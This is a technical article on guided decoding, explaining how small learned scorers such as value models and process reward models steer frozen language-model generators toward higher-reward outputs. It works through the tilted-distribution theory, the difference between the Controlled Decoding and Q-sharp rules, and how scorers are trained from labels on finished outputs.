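# Guided decoding with learned scorers: steering autoregressive generators by judging partial outputs

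## Generating piece by piece, and judging before the end

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a generative model while it is producing its output. It uses two models, a generator and a scorer. The generator is typically a large language model that already writes fluently, and steering does not change it. The scorer is usually much smaller. It takes in the unfinished output and returns a number, which a short program uses to favour some continuations over others, or to drop one draft and continue with a better one. Researchers have used the approach to make translations more formal, keep chat replies harmless and raise the share of mathematics problems that a model gets right.

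### One token after another

An autoregressive generator builds its output from small pieces called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the generator takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the generator again on the longer prefix. The loop stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of many small conditional probabilities:

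$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{1:i-1}$ is everything before it. One can picture all the possible outputs as a tree, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, do. The prompt is the root, each token is a branch and each finished output is a leaf. Ordinary sampling walks down the tree once and never climbs back up.

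The generation loop never deletes a token. If an unlucky draw in the second line of a solution sets up the wrong equation, every later probability depends on that equation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) write in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that autoregressive models have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, and that a solution that veers off course soon becomes unrecoverable.

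That was a fair description of 2021 models. Newer reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, often stop and try another approach. But they do this by adding text, so the mistaken passage stays in the prefix. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a mistaken opening affects answers to competition mathematics problems. They took a correct closing passage from a model's own solution, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and placed the passage at the start of a new attempt. In a second version, they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly 94.8% of the time from the correct opening and 28.5% from the altered one. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time.

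A planted near-answer is a harsh test because it gives the model a conclusion as well as a mistake. On a separate set of 53 problems with naturally flawed openings, Liao and colleagues found smaller losses, between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points for most models, and none for the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Larger models may therefore recover from early errors more easily, but the problem persists in small models, at least. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen models for an immediate answer and then for a fully reasoned one. When the immediate answer was wrong, full reasoning returned the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of these repeated errors probably come from a fixed weakness in the model rather than the influence of an earlier choice, but either way, letting one run continue for longer is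 an unreliable way to correct them.

### What "frozen weights" means

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn a prefix into next-token probabilities. Training sets the weights, and the usual way to change a model's behaviour is to alter them with further training. In guided decoding, the weights stay frozen and the program steers the generator from outside, either by adjusting its probabilities before the next draw or by choosing among drafts it has already sampled.

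A scorer can be reused with different generators. The scorer in *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) needs only the generator's output probabilities, so it can be used with any generator that splits text into the same tokens. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a scorer's benefits carried over to a base model that hadn't been used in its training. The scorer can also be small. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. They suspected that the scorer often relied on fairly coarse cues. If so, scoring needs less compute, but there is reason for some caution about what the scores mean.

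### Three kinds of scorer

A **reward model** rates finished outputs. It is trained on judgements of complete outputs, such as people's choices between two replies to the same question, or automatic checks of whether a solution reached the right answer.

A **value model** takes a prefix and predicts how good the finished output will be if a stated model completes it. The everyday counterpart is the bookmaker's odds at half-time. Those odds depend on the score so far and also on who will play the second half: send off the goalkeeper and they should move, even though the score has not. In symbols,

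$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\text{finished output}) \mid \text{prefix} \,\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward of the finished output and the average runs over roll-outs, that is, completions that the stated model samples from that prefix. If 30 of 100 roll-outs from a half-written solution end in the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of that prefix is about 0.3.

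A **process reward model** (PRM) rates each step of a multi-step solution. Some PRMs learn from people's labels of each step as correct or incorrect. Others learn from roll-outs, with each step labelled by how often the completions that follow it succeed. This second kind of PRM is a value model applied at the end of each step.

A judge of finished work assesses the text as it stands, while a forecaster of unfinished work estimates how it will turn out. The two are easy to confuse because both return a single number. One task that Yang and Klein set their system was to complete a Shakespearean couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymes with "fear". After seven syllables, the line read "for this shall be the end. That's", and the system then chose "pretty". A judge of finished couplets would fail the line at this point because it has nine syllables, does not rhyme and stops mid-sentence.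 A forecaster should rate it highly because "clear", the word the system chose next, supplies the tenth syllable and the rhyme and completes the sentence.

Step correctness differs from both. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels need only reflect whether the step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. For example, a pupil can write five true equations that don't help solve the problem. Conversely, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a strong model can continue from a flawed step and still reach the right answer, so roll-outs will label the flawed step as good.

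Zhang and colleagues show that the distinction affects how well a PRM locates errors. They trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions with roll-out labels and another on about 264,000 with human step labels. The PRM with human labels was much better at locating the first wrong step in a solution, despite training on less than a third as many solutions. It scored 56.5 against 40.1, on a scale that rewards both catching errors and accepting correct work. The PRM with roll-out labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. However, a majority vote over the same kind of eight-solution sample reached 66.2%, so neither PRM was much use as a selector in this test.

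### From best-of-N to scoring prefixes

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which scores only complete outputs. The program samples N outputs independently from the generator, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 64$, this is about 96%. That is an upper limit on the success rate of best-of-N, because the scorer must still give a successful output the highest score. The value of $p$ also varies between problems, and where it is close to zero, no practical N helps.

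Cobbe and colleagues argued for best-of-N using GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They trained a scorer on these labels and, at test time, returned the top-ranked of 100 new solutions. This improved results by roughly as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The gain did not grow indefinitely with N, because sampling more solutions also produces more wrong solutions that the scorer ranks highly, a problem known as over-optimisation.

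Best-of-N wastes computation because the generator finishes every draft, even one that goes wrong in its second line. Suppose that a solution takes ten steps, that the generator gets each step right half the time, and that any wrong step ruins the solution. A complete draft then succeeds once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts on average, so best-of-N has to write about a thousand drafts, or ten thousand steps. If a perfect scorer instead checks each step and the generator redraws the wrong ones, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole solution takes about twenty. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give the general version of this argument in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. In some cases, the computation required grows exponentially with output length if selection waits for finished outputs, but only linearly if selection happens at each step.

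Real scorers are imperfect, so the actual savings are smaller than that, but they still exist. Mudgal and colleagues applied best-of-N to blocks, which are short runs of tokens. The program samples several candidate blocks, keeps the one whose prefix scores highest, and repeats from there. In their experiments, this matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. Text can also start to appear after one block, whereas best-of-N has to finish every draft first. Liao and colleagues selected only once, early on. They generated the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts at each problem, finished only the 16 that a PRM rated highest, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was nearly the same as with voting over all 64 attempts (70.1% against 70.2% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model), using less than 30% of the tokens.

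The drawback of pruning prefixes is that the program rejects outputs based on a forecast, whereas best-of-N generates each output in full before rejecting any. Hariri and colleagues point out that once the program has cut every prefix that leads to a correct output, no amount of later computation can recover that output. Some early checks are safe. For example, a line of verse that already has eleven syllables can't become a ten-syllable line. But a learned scorer generally can't guarantee that a prefix it rejects would have led to a bad output. The scorer also needs enough text to make a useful forecast. When Liao and colleagues made their cut at 256 tokens instead of 512, accuracy fell.

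### A short history

Modern work on scoring prefixes took shape in 2021, when Yang and Klein trained small classifiers to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality or a given rhyme. On the couplet task, their system met all the formal requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a retrained version of the generator. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues trained a scorer to predict success after every token. They used it only to rank finished solutions, but found that it eventually beat a scorer trained only on complete solutions. In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues replaced yes-or-no attributes with general rewards and recast the prefix scorer as a value function. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) instead trained a PRM on human step labels, and it picked correct solutions from large samples more reliably than either a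 reward model or majority voting. Longer reasoning traces then made steps hard to define. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided defining them by training a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million traces labeled only by final outcome. With this model, a generator of the same size averaged 45.7% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 39.7% for majority voting with the same budget of 256 generations. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained the value model on outputs it had helped steer, since a model trained only on unsteered text may misjudge the better text that steering produces. The most recent work is largely about scorer errors. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that small errors can build up over a long output, and proposed a sampler that sometimes backs up and deletes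 what it has written. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned step checker turns a weak generator into a highly accurate one. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends backtracking to continuous outputs, and in its tests a worse scorer slowed the method down without changing its end result. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) proves a bound in which stronger steering magnifies the scorer's errors, and recommends setting the strength of guidance by how much one trusts the scorer.

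Three questions recur throughout this work. The first is what the scorer should predict. This has an exact answer once the goal is fixed, and the goal is usually a tilted distribution, which is the generator's own distribution reweighted towards outputs with higher reward. The second is how a scorer can learn to rate prefixes when only finished outputs have labels, so that one label has to account for thousands of tokens. The third is how the scorer's errors affect the output, since the program searches for whatever scores highest, including prefixes that the scorer wrongly rates too highly.

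## What a perfect scorer would predict

What a scorer should predict depends on the goal of the steering. In most of the theory, the goal is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the generator. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce the single highest-scoring output every time. Replies would lose all variety, and because real reward models are imperfect, that output might score well for a bad reason. The penalty also helps keep the generator's fluency and general knowledge.

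### The objective and its solution

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the generator gives to a finished output $x$, and $\pi(x)$ for its probability under steering. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\,r(x)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the steered outputs. The second is zero when steering changes nothing, and it grows as steering favours outputs that the generator would rarely write. The number $\beta$, called the temperature, sets how heavily the second term counts against the first. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra nat of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by at least 0.1. Developers use the same objective when they retrain a generator on human preferences, but they optimise it by changing the generator's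 weights.

One distribution maximises $J$, and it has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right]$$

This is the tilted distribution. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{P(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the terms in $P$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

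The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. This result is old, but Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) give recent versions. The last equation also shows that any other $\pi$ falls short of the best value by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Rohatgi and colleagues can therefore treat doing well on the objective and sampling accurately from the tilted distribution as the same task.

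If one output earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose that a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. At $\beta = 1$, tilting multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which raises the chance of success from 5% to about 12.5%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the chance exceeds 99.9%. Outputs with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions, keep their relative frequencies. Outputs that the generator would never write still have zero probability after tilting.

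*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The generator is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to the likelihood of the evidence that the output is good, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

### From whole outputs to single tokens

To apply this formula during generation, the program needs a rule for the next token. For a prefix $s$, let

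$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\,e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid s\,\right]$$

This is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the completions that the unsteered generator would write from $s$. We call this average the exponential value. For a finished output, $W$ is $e^{r/\beta}$ because nothing remains to be generated. For the bare prompt, $W$ equals $Z$.

How often does a draw from the tilted distribution begin with $s$? Add up the tilted probabilities of all the outputs that start that way. Each contains the factor $P(s)$, and what is left of the sum is the average that defines $W$:

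$$\pi^*(s) = \sum_{x \text{ starting with } s} \frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{P(s)\,W(s)}{Z}$$

The probability of a token $t$ after $s$ is the ratio of two such terms, one for the longer prefix $st$ and one for $s$:

$$\pi^*(t \mid s) = P(t \mid s)\,\frac{W(st)}{W(s)}$$

$Z$ no longer appears, and the program can also ignore $W(s)$ because it is the same for every candidate token. The program multiplies each next-token probability by the exponential value of the prefix that the token would create, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples a token.

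The rule is exact for outputs of any length. When the step probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, the $W$ in each step's numerator cancels the $W$ in the next step's denominator. Only the first denominator and the last numerator remain, which gives the tilted distribution, $P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the same identity and credit Yang and Klein with observing it earlier.

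A perfect scorer for this objective would therefore predict $W$, or something from which a program can compute $W$. Many papers instead use $\beta\log W(s)$, usually called the "soft value", because it is in the same units as the reward.

### When the reward is yes or no

If an output either passes or fails, one can replace the exponential weight with 1 for passing outputs and 0 for failing ones. The tilted distribution is then the generator's own distribution restricted to passing outputs, and $W(s)$ is the chance that the generator's continuation from $s$ passes.

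A scorer that reports only whether success is still possible can distort how often each successful output appears. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and a string passes if it contains at least one 0. Seven of the eight three-digit strings pass, so each should appear one time in seven. A scorer that reports only possibility allows either digit until the string reads 11, then forces a 0. As a result, 110 appears a quarter of the time and the other six strings an eighth of the time each. A scorer that reports the chance of success gives 1 after an opening 0 and 3/4 after an opening 1, so the program opens with 0 four times in seven. Choosing the later digits the same way makes each passing string appear one time in seven. The distortion may not matter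 for proofs or code, where, as Botta and colleagues note, people often want only one good output.

The exponential form also works for yes-or-no rewards. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the chance of success from $s$ is $p$, then $W(s) = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$. A scorer that predicts $p$ is therefore enough to compute $W(s)$ at every temperature.

### Controlled Decoding solves a different problem

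Mudgal and colleagues steer with the expected reward, $V(s)$, which is the output of a value model. Their rule multiplies each next-token probability by $e^{V(st)/\beta}$ (they write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$). They therefore average the reward before taking the exponential, while the exact rule does these steps in the opposite order. The two weights are equal when every completion of a prefix earns the same reward. Otherwise the exact weight is larger, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

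Their rule is also an exact solution, but to a token-by-token objective. At each prefix, it maximises the expected final reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the next token alone, assuming that the unsteered generator will write everything after that token. Applying the proof above to a single token gives $e^{V/\beta}$. The assumption is wrong because the program will steer the later tokens too, so $V$ is a forecast for a continuation that the program will not produce.

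Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a remark after their theorem, where they call the tokenwise formulation "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" used in standard retraining methods. They still compare all methods on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence over whole outputs, and note that this favours the retraining methods, which optimise that trade-off directly.

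Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (read "Q-sharp"), object that steering by plain expected reward does not generally solve the whole-output problem, and that the expected reward can be arbitrarily far from the soft value. Their method steers with the soft value, which they compute from a learned forecast of the generator's rewards. Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is over which objective matters. The objection seems fair, since most people who add a KL penalty care about the finished text, and Mudgal and colleagues themselves evaluate on it.

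Zhang's calculation for a rule of the same form shows where the two targets differ. Multiplying the tokenwise rule's probabilities along a whole output gives the tilted probability divided by one factor for each prefix, up to a constant. The divisor at $s$ is the generator's average of $e^{(V(st)-V(s))/\beta}$ over the next token. It equals 1 where the choice of token doesn't affect the expected reward, and it grows as the choice matters more. The two targets agree only if these divisors multiply to the same number for every output. Otherwise, the tokenwise rule gives less probability than the tilted target does to outputs that pass through prefixes where the next token matters most, which are also where steering can help most.

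### A tree with two branches

Zhou and colleagues use a tree to illustrate the problem. The first choice is between left and right. Left always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the generator makes a second choice, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.95. Suppose the generator picks left and right equally often and $\beta = 0.1$.

The expected reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. The tokenwise weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the program goes left about 62% of the time. Under the exact rule, the weight of left is still $e^{1}$, but the weight of right is $0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95 \approx 1{,}102$, so the program goes right about 400 times as often as left. The table gives the values in units of reward and includes the same calculation at $\beta = 1$.

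| Temperature | Rule | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Expected reward | 0.10 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.1 | Exact | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| 1 | Expected reward | 0.10 | 0.05 | 51.2% |
| 1 | Exact | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50.4% |

The exact value of a prefix is the reward that later steering can reach, minus the KL penalty for that steering. A branch that succeeds one time in twenty without steering is therefore worth 0.70. Raising the probability of the good choice from 0.05 to 1 takes $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats of KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.30, which leaves 0.70 of the reward of 1.

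Once on the right, both the tokenwise rule and the exact rule pick the reward of 1 about 99.9% of the time. The tokenwise rule goes wrong at the first choice, because its score for right is based on what the generator would do next without guidance. The tokenwise rule's average reward is about 0.44, while the exact rule's is nearly 1. Subtracting the KL penalty reduces these to 0.32 and 0.63.

At $\beta = 1$, the penalty for the same 3.0 nats would be 3.0, far more than the reward of 1 for success. The best policy on the right is then a mild tilt, which raises the chance of success from 5% to 12.5%. The right branch is then worth about 0.08, a little less than the certain 0.1 on the left. The exact rule switches from right to left as the temperature rises past roughly 0.73. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the soft value rises from the expected reward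 at high temperature to the best reachable reward at low temperature, or from 0.05 to 1 for the right branch. The tokenwise rule favours left at every temperature, and Zhou and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ shrinks to zero it always goes left and receives 0.1.

They also argue that the tokenwise rule can end up further from the generator than the exact rule does. Writing $p_L$ and $p_R$ for the generator's probabilities of going left and right, they give limiting KL divergences of $\log(1/p_L)$ for the tokenwise rule and $\log(1/p_R)$ for the exact one. The second figure seems to omit the choice inside the right branch, which adds another $\log 20$. With that included, the tokenwise rule ends up further away only if the generator goes right more than 20 times as often as left. With equally likely branches and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact rule moves further, by about 3.7 nats against 1.2, and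 earns enough extra reward to justify the larger divergence.

The tree is an extreme case, and in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests the exact value improved single-attempt accuracy over Controlled Decoding by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. But the two rules can differ noticeably even on ordinary pass-or-fail tasks, where both need only the chance of success. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and two equally likely tokens lead to success 2% and 1% of the time, the exact rule prefers the better one by about 2 to 1, and the tokenwise rule by 1.1 to 1. If the chances are 80% and 40%, the exact preference is still 2 to 1, but the tokenwise preference is 55 to 1. At low temperatures the exact preference depends on the ratio of the chances and the tokenwise preference on their difference, so the tokenwise rule steers too weakly on problems that the generator rarely solves and too strongly on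 those it often solves.

### When some of the luck is outside the generator

The exact value treats all the uncertainty in a completion as something that steering can influence. This is true for plain text, where the next prefix is always the old one plus the chosen token, but not when a program inserts random material from outside, such as a web search result. In Zhang's minimal counterexample, the generator has only one possible action, and a fair coin then sets the reward to 1 or 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft-value formula gives about 0.93, but the average reward is 0.5 however the generator is steered. The remedy is to calculate backwards from the end, taking a plain average over the environment's random draws and an exponential average over the generator's.

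### Why the exact value is out of reach

$W(s)$ is an average over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences for just the next ten tokens, so a program can't go through them all.

There is no general shortcut either. Botta and colleagues construct a generator of binary strings that contains a secret string. A valid output is possible only after the generator has written that secret, and no other prefix reveals anything about it. The expected number of queries that any method needs doubles with each extra digit. In a second construction, the generator chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, and a finished string is valid only if it picks out numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A program can check this quickly, but finding such a string is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all cases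 would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which none has been found in decades of research. A program that could compute $W$ quickly would solve the knapsack problem digit by digit, using the rule above.

Estimating $W$ from fresh roll-outs at each step works only where success is fairly common. On the right branch of the tree, 20 roll-outs have about a 36% chance of all failing. When they do, the estimate of $W$ is 1, below the 2.72 on the left, so the program wrongly favors the left branch. Where one completion in a million succeeds, the program would need millions of roll-outs for every candidate token at every position.

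Rohatgi and colleagues use coverage to measure how much work a prefix scorer saves. Coverage is the largest ratio, over all finished outputs, of the tilted probability to the generator's. In the worst case, any method that uses only final rewards needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to coverage. With exact values for prefixes, the work depends instead on the length times the largest such ratio for a single token. In the tree at $\beta = 0.1$, the best output is about 40 times as likely under the tilted distribution as under the generator, but the two choices that lead to it contribute factors of only 2 and 20.

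The usual solution is to run the roll-outs beforehand and fit a model to their results, in the hope that it generalises to other prefixes. With unlimited roll-outs and a flexible enough model, a least-squares fit to $e^{r/\beta}$ would converge to $W$, while a fit to the reward $r$ would converge to the expected reward $V$. Knowing $V$ is enough when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, because $V$ is then the probability of success and $W$ can be computed from it. In practice, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, limited data, imperfect optimisation and the limits of the model all leave errors.

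## Training a scorer from labels on finished outputs

Once the roll-outs are collected, training a scorer is ordinary supervised learning. Each prefix gets the label given to its completion, so nobody has to judge unfinished text. A network trains on many of these labeled prefixes and learns to predict the label for new ones.

### The recipe

1. Choose prompts like the ones the system will face.
2. Sample prefixes. A model writes an output for each prompt, and the program cuts it at some point. The text before the cut is the roll-in.
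3. Complete each prefix with one fixed roll-out model, often the frozen generator itself.
4. Label the finished output. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known one. For a quality such as helpfulness, a reward model's score becomes the label.
5. Copy the label to the prefixes of that output.
6. Fit a small network that takes in a prefix and predicts the copied label.

If the frozen generator writes the whole output, every prefix already comes with a completion, so there is no need to cut and restart. Yang and Klein (2021) used this approach, turning each labelled text into many training examples, one per prefix, all with the label of the whole text.

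For the couplet task, they sampled 10 million passages from GPT2-Medium, the generator they wanted to steer, and cut up to ten syllables off the end of each. They used simple rules to label the examples, then trained three small recurrent networks, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. When steering, they added the three log-probabilities, on the assumption that the properties are roughly independent. Training separate networks was probably necessary because the 10 million passages contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single network for predicting complete success would have been trained almost entirely on failures.

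### Why copied labels average out

Taken one at a time, copied labels look wrong. If completions of a half-written solution succeed 30% of the time, each copy of that prefix still carries a 1 or a 0. But the network has to return one number $v$ for all the copies, and its average squared error at prefix $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v-r)^2 \mid s\right] = \left(v - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)$$

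The variance does not depend on $v$, so the best prediction is the expected final label, 0.3 in this case. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gives the same best prediction. With success probability $p$, the average loss is $-p\log v-(1-p)\log(1-v)$, which is smallest at $v=p$. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, when training with squared error, a gradient step computed from copied labels equals, on average, the step computed from the true expected rewards. The noise in the labels slows learning but does not bias it.

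This argument holds only if the label comes from a completion that the roll-out model wrote from that same prefix. If a stronger model writes the solution and the program copies its label to every prefix, the scorer learns the stronger model's chances of success. The argument also idealises the averaging, because a long prefix usually appears only once in the data. In practice, the network averages over prefixes that it treats as similar, so the forecast's quality depends on how well it groups them.

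### From 94,000 problems to one loss

Value-Guided Search, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues for long reasoning traces, applied the recipe on a large scale. They started with 94,000 problems from the public OpenR1-Math collection and removed those that a program could not check reliably, such as multiple-choice and multi-part questions, which left about 50,000. For each problem, they generated 14 starting traces with four DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and cut every trace at four random points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then completed each of the 56 prefixes, and a checker labelled the results. They dropped the problems on which all 56 completions failed, roughly a tenth, and kept about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million completions. Labelling every step would have taken far more computation, since a response from these models typically contains hundreds of line breaks.

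Dropping problems with no successful completions removes faulty questions, but it also makes the scorer somewhat overestimate the chance of success on very hard problems. Suppose each completion of a problem has a 1% chance of success. The problem is kept only if at least one of 56 completions succeeds, which happens about 43% of the time. Among the problems of this kind that are kept, the average success rate in the labels is therefore about 2.3%.

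Wang and colleagues wanted to cut traces more often near the beginning, where outcomes are harder to predict. However, they give the probability of cutting at token $i$ as proportional to $\sqrt{i}$, which puts only about 35% of cuts in the first half. The formula may be a slip, because their histogram shows many long completions, which early cuts would produce.

Each completion gets one of three labels: correct, incorrect, or unfinished at the limit of 16,384 tokens. The last two both earn a reward of 0. Keeping them apart plausibly gives the network more to learn from, because a trace that goes round in circles looks different from one that is heading confidently for a wrong answer. The scorer is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small three-output network in place of its next-token layer. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of problems $x_i$, roll-ins $y_i$, completions $z_i$ and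 labels $\kappa_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{1}{|z_i|}\sum_{h=0}^{|z_i|-1}\log f\left(x_i,\,y_i,\,z_i^{:h}\right)[\kappa_i]$$

Here $z_i^{:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of the completion, and $f(\cdot)[\kappa_i]$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the right label. The inner sum includes every position in the completion, because the roll-out model wrote all the text after it, but skips positions in the roll-in, where a different model may have written the text that follows. The 2.5 million labels therefore provide 14.4 billion training positions per pass through the data.

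The factor $1/|z_i|$ gives short completions more weight at each position, so the best fit to this loss is a weighted average of the completions' rewards, not the expected reward that Wang and colleagues state. If half the completions from a prefix are correct and 4,000 tokens long, and the other half run for 12,000 tokens without finishing, the loss is smallest when the scorer predicts a 75% chance of success, although the true chance is 50%. If lengths differ in the same way across prefixes, the ranking of prefixes hardly changes, so a search that only compares scores may not suffer. A method that needs accurate probabilities could be affected.

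Training took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. Wang and colleagues chose the final version of the scorer based on its results on the 2024 AIME. Their reported average covers four competitions, including the 2024 AIME, so the figure for that competition is not a fully independent test.

### Whose success does the scorer predict?

The roll-out model was small mainly to save computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full-length output from the 14-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much computation as one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the data set needed millions of completions. A roll-out model can't be too weak, though, or nearly every label will be a failure.

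The resulting score estimates the chance that the *small* model would finish correctly, whichever model is writing. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the scores will often be too low, which is harmless if the same prefixes give both models the best chance of success. But when a solution opens with a substitution that only the larger model could carry through, the scorer may prefer a laborious enumeration that the small model can complete.

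The results are consistent with this worry but don't isolate it as the cause. Guided search beat majority voting by 6.0 percentage points with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, 5.9 with a 7-billion one and 1.4 with a 14-billion one. On the 2025 AIME, the 14-billion model scored 59.6% with guidance and 67.0% without it. The number of generations per problem also fell from 256 to 64 as the models grew, so generator size was not the only difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's traces differ from those the scorer was trained on. The training data included openings from larger models, but the smallest model always generated the text after each cut.

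Scorers for conversational quality seem to transfer more easily to new generators. Liu and colleagues trained a value model on outputs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to steer generators on an instruction-following task. The average score rose by 11.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter generator, 11.8 for the 3-billion and 12.8 for the 8-billion. When Mudgal and colleagues swapped in new generators, block-by-block guidance still performed about as well as best-of-N. One likely reason is that the generator's skill has less effect on whether a reply is polite or harmless than on whether a proof is correct.

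### Loss function and output format

Zhou and colleagues tested several of these design choices separately while developing Q-sharp. They used a scorer based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to steer 8-billion-parameter generators. The table shows the share of validation problems solved in a single attempt. The generator was Llama 3 for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 for MATH, a collection of competition problems.

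| Labelled prefixes per completion | Scorer output | Loss | Rounds of data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One number | Cross-entropy | 1 | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| All | One per vocabulary token | Cross-entropy | 1 | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| All | One number | Squared error | 1 | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| All | One number | Cross-entropy | 1 | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| All | One number | Cross-entropy | 2 | 83.5% | 68.5% |

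Copying each completion's label to all of its prefixes made the largest difference, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. It helped even though prefixes of the same completion are far from independent examples, since they share one label that may be due to luck. The other changes added between 0.9 and 2.0 points. The validation sets held a tenth of each benchmark's original training problems, so one point is roughly ten problems and no single comparison is decisive. Each change did help on both benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring.

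Cross-entropy and squared error are both minimised by predicting the true chance of success, but they penalise errors differently. If a scorer rates a prefix with a 2% chance of success at 0.2%, and one with a 50% chance at 48.2%, both predictions are off by 1.8 percentage points. Squared error penalises them equally, while cross-entropy penalises the first over 40 times as heavily. Cross-entropy therefore suits the exact steering rule at low temperature, which depends on the ratio between the chances of success. Under that rule, the tenfold underestimate makes a token about ten times less likely relative to its rivals, while the error at 50% has little effect.

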